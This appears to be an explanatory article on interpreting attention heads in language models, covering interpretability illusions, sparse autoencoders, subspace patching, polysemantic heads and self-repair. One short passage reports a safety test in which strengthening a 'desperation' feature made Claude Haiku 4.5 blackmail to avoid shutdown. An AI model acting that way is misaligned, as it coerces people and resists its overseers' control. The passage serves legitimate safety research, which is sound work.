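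$$h_i = W_O \sum_j G_{ij}\,A_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad P(G_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-q_i\cdot k_j)}$$

Each gate $G_{ij}$ is either 0 or 1. Unlike a small softmax weight, a closed gate blocks the link completely. The head doesn't rescale the remaining weights, so it can also take in nothing. Further training then minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to a chosen limit on the model's prediction error. The penalty on open gates automatically rises while the error is under the limit and falls when the error exceeds it.

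Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 and to OLMo-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. In GPT-2, 0.22% of links stayed open, and in OLMo, 0.44%. For the 64-token texts used with GPT-2, that leaves fewer than ten open links per head, so a typical head takes in nothing at most positions. Prediction error rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo, which raised perplexity by about 2% and 4%.

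The remaining circuits were much smaller. When GPT-2 had to copy the next letter of a repeated sequence, 9 heads accounted for 90% of its preference for the right letter, compared with 61 in the original model. Across the other tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer connections.

For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carried 80% of the influence from the "large" features to the answer "small", whereas the original GPT-2 needed more than forty. Draye and colleagues consider this result consistent with the antonym case in Haiku. However, suppressing "opposite" features in Haiku's queries changed the answer, while in the sparse GPT-2 these features acted mainly through the keys, and the queries depended mostly on features for bracketed words.

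A sparse model is easier to explain, but the training that made it sparse could have moved a computation to different heads or replaced it with a simpler one that predicts nearly as well. Similar prediction error doesn't rule this out, so a circuit found in the sparse model is a hypothesis that researchers would still need to test in the original.

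## Why a readable feature may not be the one the model uses

Explanations of attention scores usually end in a label, such as "name of an aunt or uncle" or "second item in a parallel pair". A readable label makes an explanation plausible, but that is no evidence that it is faithful. The claim that a head matches a concept rests on four premises, and each needs its own evidence:

| Premise | Evidence that would support it |
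|---|---|
| The direction is active on examples of the concept | The texts on which it is strongest share the concept |
| The concept describes all of the direction's activity | The label predicts when the direction is active and when it isn't, in many kinds of text |
| The head reads the direction | The direction strongly affects the head's attention scores or what it writes |
| Reading it changes the output | Altering the direction where the head reads it changes the prediction as the label implies |

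The texts on which a feature is strongest, the usual source of its label, bear directly only on the premise in the top row.

### One direction, several meanings

Even a clear pattern in the strongest examples can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia sentences, and online novels. They represented each sentence by BERT's final vector at the start marker. Then they chose a neuron, here one of the vector's 768 entries, and read the ten sentences in each collection with the highest values for that neuron.

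The Quora sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with dates, and in the novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a convincing label for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

To measure how common this was, two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the researchers had chosen the sentences using a direction or at random.

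| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both people saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values of a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, and the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. People also sometimes saw a shared concept in sentences that no direction had selected (bottom row), which casts doubt on whether a direction is active on the concept at all. Some of these shared concepts may be real, since each collection covers a narrow range of topics.

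A two-dimensional example shows how one direction can seem to have several meanings. Suppose that a direction measures only the first entry of a vector, that questions about songs lie near (5, 3), and that sentences with dates lie near (5, −4). Both groups have a value of about 5 along this direction. If the songs are in Quora and the dates are in Wikipedia, someone who looked only at Quora would label the direction "songs", someone who looked only at Wikipedia would label it "dates", and each label would fit the examples that person saw. A head that read only this direction would respond about equally to both groups, so it would be wrong to say that the head detects songs. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the four text collections they studied do occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, and that similar sentences lie close together within each region.

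They also found that some meanings hold more widely. Within a single collection, the frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased in 23% to 30% of the word–neuron pairs they checked, against 1.7% by chance. Only about 1.6% of pairs changed in the same direction in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce. So individual directions can have a stable meaning, though reading ten sentences from one source is a poor way to find it.

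### Readable features from random weights

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly to avoid directions with several meanings, and they also test the labels of the resulting features more strictly. One language model writes a description of a feature from examples. A model then uses that description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones on which the feature is active. The test includes tokens on which the feature is inactive, so it helps check whether the concept describes all of the feature's activity. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

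Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on each model and on three versions of it that had learned little or nothing. The first had every weight matrix replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, the second kept the trained embeddings and output matrix but randomised the rest, and the third used the weights Pythia had before training. In the largest model, the scores for the randomised versions overlapped with those for the trained one.

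A control shows that the test doesn't give high scores to just any description. Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with a new random vector every time the token occurred. The scores then fell almost to chance.

The readable features of the random networks were mostly very simple. The researchers measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks it tended to stay low, because many features responded to only one token or a few. A label such as "the word *bank*" can be accurate in a random network because the word still has a consistent vector and the random layers don't erase it. Heap and colleagues suggest that such layers may preserve the sparse structure of language or even add to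 it, but don't settle which.

This result matters for attention because a QK attribution splits the attention score into terms that sum to it exactly, for any QK matrix. It would produce a ranked list of labelled feature pairs even for a head with random weights, so readable labels and an exact sum can't show that training taught the head to match those features.

Two earlier studies found clear differences between trained and random transformers. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that label scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Random versions of Heap and colleagues' smallest models also scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders recovered far more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that text is a special case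 because a concept in language often goes with a rare word, so a feature for the word looks like a feature for the concept. In chess, no single rare token marks a knight fork.

These findings limit the result but don't refute it. The paper was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites it under that title. The present title makes a narrower claim, which the evidence supports better. Heap and colleagues accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but they object to treating a high average score as proof of learned computation.

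### Changing the output through an unused direction

A head's queries can draw on only part of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, they ignore at least 704 of its 768 dimensions. A feature can be readable, and even important elsewhere in the model, while lying mostly in that ignored part. Researchers can check this from the head's matrices, but they often intervene instead, using subspace patching. They replace the part of a vector that lies along the proposed direction with the corresponding part from another prompt and see whether the output changes accordingly.

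In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such an intervention can succeed with a direction the model doesn't normally use. In a small version of their example, a component has two entries. The first always equals the input, but later layers ignore it. The second could affect the output but is 0 for every input. A separate pathway also carries the input, and the output equals the value on that pathway plus twice the second entry. The input is 1 for prompt A and −1 for prompt B.

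| Run | First entry | Second entry | Separate pathway | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| A, with the first entry from B | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, with the second entry from B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, with the diagonal part from B | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The bottom row exchanges the part along the diagonal direction, (1, 1). B's vector minus A's is (−2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (−1, −1). Adding that part to A's vector gives (0, −1), and the output becomes the same as B's. However, exchanging either entry alone doesn't change the output, and the pathway that actually carries the input still holds A's value. The diagonal exchange works because it uses the difference between the prompts in the first entry to change the second entry, which can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first entry *disconnected* and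 the second *dormant*.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task in which the model must choose "Mary" over the repeated name "John". Wang and colleagues had earlier found heads that output the repeated name's position, and later heads that use this signal in their queries to attend to the other name. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that carries the signal, using an algorithm that picks the direction that changes the output most when exchanged. They searched in the residual stream between the two groups of heads, and in an MLP layer between the same two groups that seems to play no real part in the task. In the table, the first figure is the average fall in the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means no preference remains. The second is the share of prompts on which the model switched to the wrong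 name.

| What they exchanged | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7%, 4.2% | 140.7%, 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5%, 0.2% | 127.5%, 63.1% |
| The whole vector | −8%, 0.0% | 123.6%, 54.8% |

In the MLP, removing a component that cannot influence the output also removes most of the effect. Swapping the whole vector, including the learned direction, even strengthens the right answer slightly. The search also found an effective direction after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, so its success is weak evidence of what that MLP had learned.

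There is direct evidence that attention heads read the direction learned in the residual stream, and this evidence doesn't depend on the final prediction. About 91% of the direction's length lies in the part of the stream that the queries of the three main name-copying heads can read, compared with about half for a random direction. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most shifts those heads' attention between the two names is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because everything earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it.

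Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the vectors a network produces can vary along directions that later layers partly ignore, so a partly ignored direction can be a genuine representation. Their example is the separate pathway in the toy network, which certainly carries the input. They calculate that removing the part of this pathway's direction that the output ignores leaves only 20% of the effect of exchanging it, so the test would wrongly reject the direction.

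The 20% figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which restores the full effect, but this also happens for the misleading diagonal. The toy network's output depends on only one combination of the three numbers, and rescaling turns both remainders into that combination. So the test can't distinguish the used direction from the unused one in the toy network, although it gave very different results for the MLP and the residual stream in GPT-2.

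Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction switched the answer in only 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They note that a fall in preference can sound large even when the answer stays the same. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, half of the preference is gone. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal, so three that each removed half of the preference would together reverse the answer.

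The researchers also looked for directions that change a recalled fact, such as one that makes GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. As before, removing the disconnected part destroyed the effect. But they had learned and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that it may only insert the other answer. That criticism is fair for this experiment, but it doesn't apply to the prompts about names, where the test sentences had different names, objects and wording from the training sentences.

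Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether a direction counts as part of the mechanism when its two halves never act together in a normal run. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP may contain two meaningful signals that always cancel, but they think this unlikely because a suitable direction should exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating components. Their caution seems right for claims about attention heads, because "the head matches this feature" is a claim about how the head operates in a normal run.

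### Two features for "green"

A feature can also be accurately labelled and part of the model's computation, yet have no effect on the answer under study. In the May 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic gives an example from the prompt "What is the color of grass?". Two features are active on the same token in similar middle layers. Both activate most strongly on programming texts about the colour green and directly promote words for green. Suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other leaves the answer unchanged.

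The researchers then listed the later features that each one most affects in ordinary text. The feature that mattered connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", while the other connects mainly to features for hexadecimal colour codes. They therefore asked the model for the hex value of green. Suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). The label "green" was accurate for both features but too vague to predict when either would matter.

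One test of how well labels predict effects used ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group, and the score is the average rank of the feature that changed the answer, scaled from 0 (first) to 1 (last).

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right one |
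|---|---|
| Texts on which it is strongest | 0.457 |
| The same, and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Strongest texts and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Random ranking would give 0.5, so the strongest texts were almost useless for this purpose. Even with all the information, the right feature usually ranked some way below first. There were few groups, and the researchers chose them to be difficult, so the figures don't show how often labels fail in general. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

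The same problem arose in a safety test where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognised the scenario as a test and refused. Several features seemed to concern desperation, but only one made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened. That feature's later connections involved acting on desperation, while the others' involved discussing it.

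### More than one set of features

All four premises are about a feature that someone has already found. The available features depend on the method that produced them, and a different set of features can lead to a different explanation of the same head.

Sparse autoencoders can be built with different numbers of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case with three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one might learn nine features, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with just one. Training penalises active features, so it favours the one-feature representation even though that adds no new information.

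Suppose that a head's attention score is 4 whenever the colours at two positions match and 0 otherwise. With a blue square at the query position and a blue circle at the key position, the small set gives one term, "blue" with "blue", and the large set gives one term, "blue square" with "blue circle". Both terms equal 4. But describing the head's whole behaviour takes three pairs of features from the small set and 27 from the large one. Someone who examined only this prompt with the large set might easily conclude that the head compares squares with circles.

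Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 small. They added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and measured how well the smaller one then reproduced the model's vectors. Features unlike any in the smaller autoencoder tended to reduce the error, so the smaller one had missed some information. Features that resembled existing ones tended to increase the error, because the same information was then counted twice. Some of these resembled several of the smaller autoencoder's features, which suggests that the larger autoencoder had combined them.

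Leask and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the feature directions. A feature for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A small set of features can therefore leave out something a head uses, and a large set can merge things the head treats separately. They conclude that making autoencoders larger probably won't produce a single correct set, and they advise trying several sizes for each task.

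The features for "green" came from a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder is a network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using a few features. In the cross-layer version, a feature found at one layer can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that this design rewards the transcoder for skipping intermediate steps in the model's computation. An already active feature can contribute to more layers with little added penalty, whereas activating another feature at a later layer incurs the full penalty.

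The argument's main test is a two-layer network with four binary inputs and a known algorithm. The first layer checks whether the members of each pair of inputs differ, and the second checks whether both pairs do. The transcoder reproduced every output exactly but used no features in the second layer, because it had turned the two-step computation into a table of direct links from inputs to outputs. This proves that a perfect match in outputs doesn't guarantee the right steps. The evidence from language models is only suggestive, because nobody knows their true steps, and a model might use a direct lookup where the transcoder shows one. The work also concerns MLPs, so it doesn't establish how common such shortcuts are in explanations of attention.

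Researchers can make a similar mistake without learned features, by looking for an attention pattern that fits the algorithm they expect. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) examines this problem using sequences of balanced brackets of several types. The usual algorithm keeps a list of open brackets, called a stack, and removes each bracket when it is closed. After "( [ ]", a head that followed this algorithm would attend to "(", the last bracket still open.

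Other attention patterns also work. Suppose a head gives all three brackets equal weight, and the transformed values of "[" and "]" are equal and opposite. They cancel, leaving only the contribution from "(", which the model can use to predict ")". The attention map would show no sign of a stack, but the output would point in the same direction as if the head had attended only to "(".

The paper studies two-layer transformers with a very simple first layer. It proves a necessary and sufficient condition on the attention pattern for these models to predict optimally on bracket sequences of any length. Stack-like patterns satisfy the condition, and so do quite different ones. The trained transformers typically didn't show the expected pattern. Training them to satisfy the condition more closely improved their performance on longer sequences, so the condition captures something useful that individual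 attention maps don't show. "Myopic" in the title refers to methods that examine one component at a time. Bracket matching is a very restricted task, but if a familiar algorithm needn't be visible there, its absence from a language model's attention map is weak evidence that the model isn't solving the same problem.

### What a successful intervention supports

Successful interventions are still evidence that a label captures something real about a feature, even when it leaves out other things the feature does. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, swapping the "yellow" and "red" features in a few heads' queries moved attention as predicted and reversed the answer about a banana. There would be no reason to expect this if the labels were meaningless. The direction for name position in GPT-2 also worked on sentences with new names and wording, and the heads' query matrices showed that the heads could read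 it.

The strength of that evidence depends on how specific the prediction was. Many changes to a model's vectors will disrupt an answer, so a changed answer alone supports a label only weakly. The evidence is much stronger if the answer changes to the one expected from the label, if equally large changes along other directions have less effect, and if attention shifts in the heads that supposedly read the feature. Testing on several kinds of text, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, shows how widely the label applies. A head that matches a labeled feature on one set of texts may also behave quite differently on others.

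Failed interventions also need careful interpretation, because the model may still use the feature on other questions. Someone who tested the hex-code feature only on the question about grass would have wrongly concluded that it had nothing to do with the model's answers about green.

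## Whether one head has one job

Researchers began naming attention heads in 2019. Clark and colleagues identified heads in BERT that link mentions of the same person or thing. Voita and colleagues sorted the heads of a translation model into groups. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) lists these groups as heads that attend to adjacent tokens, heads that follow grammatical relations and heads that focus on rare words. Voita and colleagues claim in their subtitle that specialised heads "do the heavy lifting" and "the rest can be pruned". In the same year, Michel and colleagues showed that removing individual heads does not reduce performance much, as Rushing and Nanda note in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024).

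Researchers still classify heads by function. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) masks heads one after another, measures performance in two languages, and sorts the heads into English, Hindi, language-agnostic and miscellaneous groups.

A name like "previous-token head" can mean that the head attends to the previous token on some set of texts. It can also mean that the head does this on all text and does nothing else, or that no other head does the same job. A clear attention pattern on texts chosen for one task supports only the first of these claims.

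### Three behaviours in one head

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for studying heads on ordinary text and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tool shows the texts on which a head attends most strongly, the tokens at both ends of each attention link, and the features that contribute to the attention score. It also splits the head's output into pairs of features, one at the attended position and one that the head promotes.

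The name "induction head" mostly still fit, but in a looser sense. In a rhyming poem, one head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. The query contained a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, the key contained one for a line break after an "ee" sound, and the head copied the line break. Other heads matched words with their translations or antonyms, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. The usual score for finding induction heads measures attention only where a token repeats exactly, so it misses this looser matching.

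Another head had a well-supported name from earlier work. It sits in an early layer and helps to compute the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found two more behaviours:

| Text | Tokens | Where the head attends |
|---|---|---|
| A new line | line break | From the line break to the previous line break |
| 1776 | "1", "776" | From "776" to "1" |
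| interpretability | "interpret", "ability" | From "ability" to "interpret" |

These cases look different to a person, but the head's queries and keys might be much the same in all of them. To check, Luger and colleagues took the links with the largest outputs and applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The queries, keys and outputs each separated into clusters, one per behaviour. The researchers treat these clusters as a source of hypotheses, since vectors can differ along directions that barely affect the score. But the three behaviours covered most of the examples they browsed, and the researchers are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning it carries out several unrelated behaviours.

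A correct description of one behaviour can still leave out the limits of that behaviour. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 the same way, and the feature labels matched "the current token is 1" with the three-digit ending. Both suggested that the head handles all of these years. When the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention maps nor the feature labels had shown this cut-off.

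### One template, many features

Kamath and colleagues found heads that retrieve the correct option for the question about the end of the Second World War. Luger and colleagues examined one of these answer-selection heads on ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples with the strongest attention. This is unsurprising, because such questions are rare and a whole head is unlikely to be used only for them.

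In this head, the queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud instead of separate clusters. The features behind individual links were more informative. In every example the researchers examined, the head copied content from the attended position, but the features that matched to direct its attention there varied. For multiple choice, they were the "correct answer" features that Kamath and colleagues had reported. In a sentiment-classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, other features matched in the same way, with key features marking content as relevant and query features indicating that the model was ready to produce it.

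The features did not overlap. For example, the query feature for multiple choice was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. One could therefore say that the head has many jobs that follow the same pattern, or that it has one general job of repeating whichever earlier item the model is about to output.

To decide between these descriptions, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up nearby. They found further features for "this is the relevant content". These features point in nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but the key matrix brings them close together. When they did the same for the years behaviour of the line-width head, the neighbours were all about years. This contrast supports the idea of a single general function, but the evidence is weaker than it looks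 because the angle between two keys depends on the arbitrary coordinates described earlier. Measuring how the same queries score both features would avoid that problem.

The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one function, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and they don't have a description precise enough to be proved wrong. "Attends to whatever is relevant" fits almost any link after the fact. With a precise description, a person or a grading model could go through thousands of texts and count the exceptions.

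### The city that doesn't belong

A third head in Haiku attends mostly between place names, with some people and sports teams. It doesn't consistently connect the items that are most closely related. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In sentences the researchers wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

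They then generated 185 sentences of the form "[five cities] are all cities in [country]", in which one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

The query and key vectors suggest how this works. After subtracting the averages over countries and over cities, a country's query had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the sign, which makes this head a clear exception to the idea that attention favours similar items. Changing the coordinates of queries and keys would change the size of each cosine but not its sign.

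The head doesn't need to detect foreign cities. If four cities that belong to the country have scores of −2, the foreign city has a score of 0, and no other position competes, the weights are

$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0}+4e^{-2}} \approx 0.65 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^{-2}}{e^{0}+4e^{-2}} \approx 0.09$$

The foreign city has the largest weight only because the head suppresses the others. The attention map would look the same if the head were searching for the odd one out. In a longer text, any unrelated word with a score of 0 would receive as much weight as the foreign city. The 98% figure doesn't measure this because it compares the cities only with one another.

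Luger and colleagues call the mechanism same-set suppression and consider it real but not a full account of the head. In ordinary text, some of the head's strongest links had nothing to do with places, and others connected places from a single region, with no odd one out. The description was therefore incomplete even for places, despite a near-perfect result on 185 artificial sentences.

### Why "Ivory" attended to "a"

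One of this head's links seemed to make no sense. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87.

When the researchers split the score into pairs of features, the largest term matched an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambia feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and that head's OV circuit writes the same Zambia features that the later head responds to. The later head therefore computed its key at "a" from a vector that already contained information about Zambia, which is K-composition, as in induction.

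Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names:

| Name in the text | Weight on "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| The other 51 African countries | 0.27 (median) |

The link almost disappears when the place fits the rest of the text, as same-set suppression predicts. But half of the other countries had weights of 0.27 or less, so being from a different country accounts for only part of the 0.87, and something about Ivory Coast itself must also matter. The researchers identified the earlier head from its attention and its OV circuit but did not report an experiment that removed its output. The route from "chikumbuso" is therefore well supported but less directly tested than the effect of changing the country.

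Someone reading the attention map could only have concluded that the head connects African countries with the indefinite article, or that the link was noise. A list of the words a head attends to most often has the same weakness, because it counts this link under "a".

The tool explains one link at a time, so it would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present and otherwise to B". A head can carry out this rule simply by giving A's keys higher scores than B's.

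### A circuit with spare heads

Naming a head after its job can also lead readers to overlook other heads that do the same job. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small handles the indirect-object prompts described earlier, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

They worked backwards from the output using path patching. This method runs the model on one sentence but replaces what one head sends to a chosen later component with what it would have sent for a sentence with unrelated names. If the model's preference for the right name falls, that connection carried useful information. Of the model's 144 heads, 26 formed the circuit, in seven groups:

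| Group | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Write information about the first "John" at the position after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, and signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | Attend from the last token to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries so that they avoid "John" |
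| Name movers | Attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name movers | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name when the regular name movers are missing |

The evidence for the three name movers looked strong. The heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. When Wang and colleagues passed the vector at a name through these heads' OV matrices, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

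They then removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences containing unrelated names. The model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%, although they had expected the circuit to fail. Other heads now copied the name, and the researchers called the eight most important ones backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names about equally, one had favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

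The name "backup" is based on one task. Rushing and Nanda report that on more varied text, backup heads sometimes copy names while the regular name movers are intact. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began copying names. So the two groups seem to respond to much the same signal, and the name movers, which are in earlier layers, usually respond first.

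The induction heads in this circuit have the expected attention pattern and copy tokens in random repeated sequences, but here the model uses their output to indicate where the repeated name is. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, later found that the signal depends on whether the repeated name had come before or after "and". When they replaced the outputs of the layers containing the induction heads with outputs from sentences that had different names and extra text but the same order around "and", the model kept 93% of its preference for the right name. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%.

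Heads that look redundant may also divide a job between them. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in its sixth layer. Kissane and colleagues found that one of them attends strongly only when at least two tokens in a row match the earlier text, while the other needs only one matching token. They took real examples with a longer match and changed the earlier text so that only one token still matched. The average attention weight on the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05 in the head that needs the longer match, but was still 0.43 in the other.

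### Why removing a head can understate its role

A head's *direct effect* is the amount its output adds to the score of the next token without any reaction from later components. Removing the head measures its *total effect*, which includes their reactions. Suppose that a head adds 2 to the score of "Mary". The two most common reactions are these:

| Later component | Its output with the head | Its output without the head | Change in the total score |
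|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over the job | 0 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Subtracts part of the head's output | −1.4 | 0 | −0.6 |

In both cases the head contributed 2, but removing it seems to show that it hardly mattered.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured such reactions in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 prompts about facts. They removed whole attention layers instead of single heads, replacing each layer's output at the last token with its output for a different prompt. Typically one later attention layer increased its contribution, and late MLPs that had been lowering the top answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two reactions together offset about 70% of the loss.

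Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy. But McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They conjecture that training might occasionally break a component anyway, which would also reward robustness.

Rushing and Nanda extended the test to single heads and to general text, using several families of models. They define self-repair as the change in the score minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Removing a head that had been helping sometimes improved the prediction.

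Part of this repair involves no other head or MLP. It comes from the last normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream and reduces this number to $S'$, which enlarges everything else. For a head in the last layer, the change in the score is

$$\Delta\ell = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

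where $\ell$ is the original score and $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If the score was 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the score falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in length has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they warn that the figure is rough. They take it as a sign that some self-repair is only a side effect of putting the model in a state that no text would produce.

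Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern in unaltered models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The outputs of neighbouring layers typically had a cosine similarity between −0.3 and −0.15. They also found that a layer adjusts its correction to the size of the previous layer's output, so removing some of that output should shrink the correction too, as in the lower row of the table. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers.

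These results change what one can conclude from the 2019 pruning studies, because a model that works without a head may still have used that head in every normal run. Removing several heads together can expose a backup, but there are too many combinations to test them all. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected their circuit and the full model differently. Random sets and whole groups revealed little difference, but a targeted search found sets for which the gap was as large as 87% of the original preference for the right name. The circuit's 26 heads were therefore not the complete mechanism.

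Self-repair casts more doubt on some heads' names than on others. Rushing and Nanda remark, from informal observation, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. A large effect from removing a head is also still evidence that the head matters for the task.

### Polysemantic heads and attention superposition

Kissane and colleagues tried to estimate how common polysemantic heads are. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every attention layer in GPT-2 small, took the ten features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads, and judged whether those features were related. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads have more than one job.

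They confirmed one case without autoencoders. The features of a head in the eleventh layer suggested that it both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and predicts the random characters at the end of web addresses. On texts made for each task, removing this head increased the prediction error more than removing any other head in its layer.

The 90% figure is less certain than this example because it depends on people's judgement of which features are related. They could misjudge the answer-selection head in Haiku, for instance, because its features for multiple choice, sentiment and dialogue look unrelated but may all serve one function. People could also mistake a head with several jobs for one with a single job, because ten features are a small sample and may not reveal everything the head does.

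Attention superposition is a different hypothesis, in which one behaviour is spread over several heads and no single head shows it. Suppose one head attends to surnames and dates, another attends to surnames and colours, and both write 1 along the same direction. A surname then produces a total of 2, and a date or a colour produces 1. If a later layer responds only to totals above 1.5, it responds only to surnames, even though each head on its own seems to attend to a strange mixture.

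A head can be polysemantic without any superposition. In GPT-2 small, a head can write along up to 64 independent directions, so it can put information about years in one direction and line breaks in another, and later layers can distinguish them. A single MLP neuron always writes along the same direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether their line-width head is also involved in superposition.

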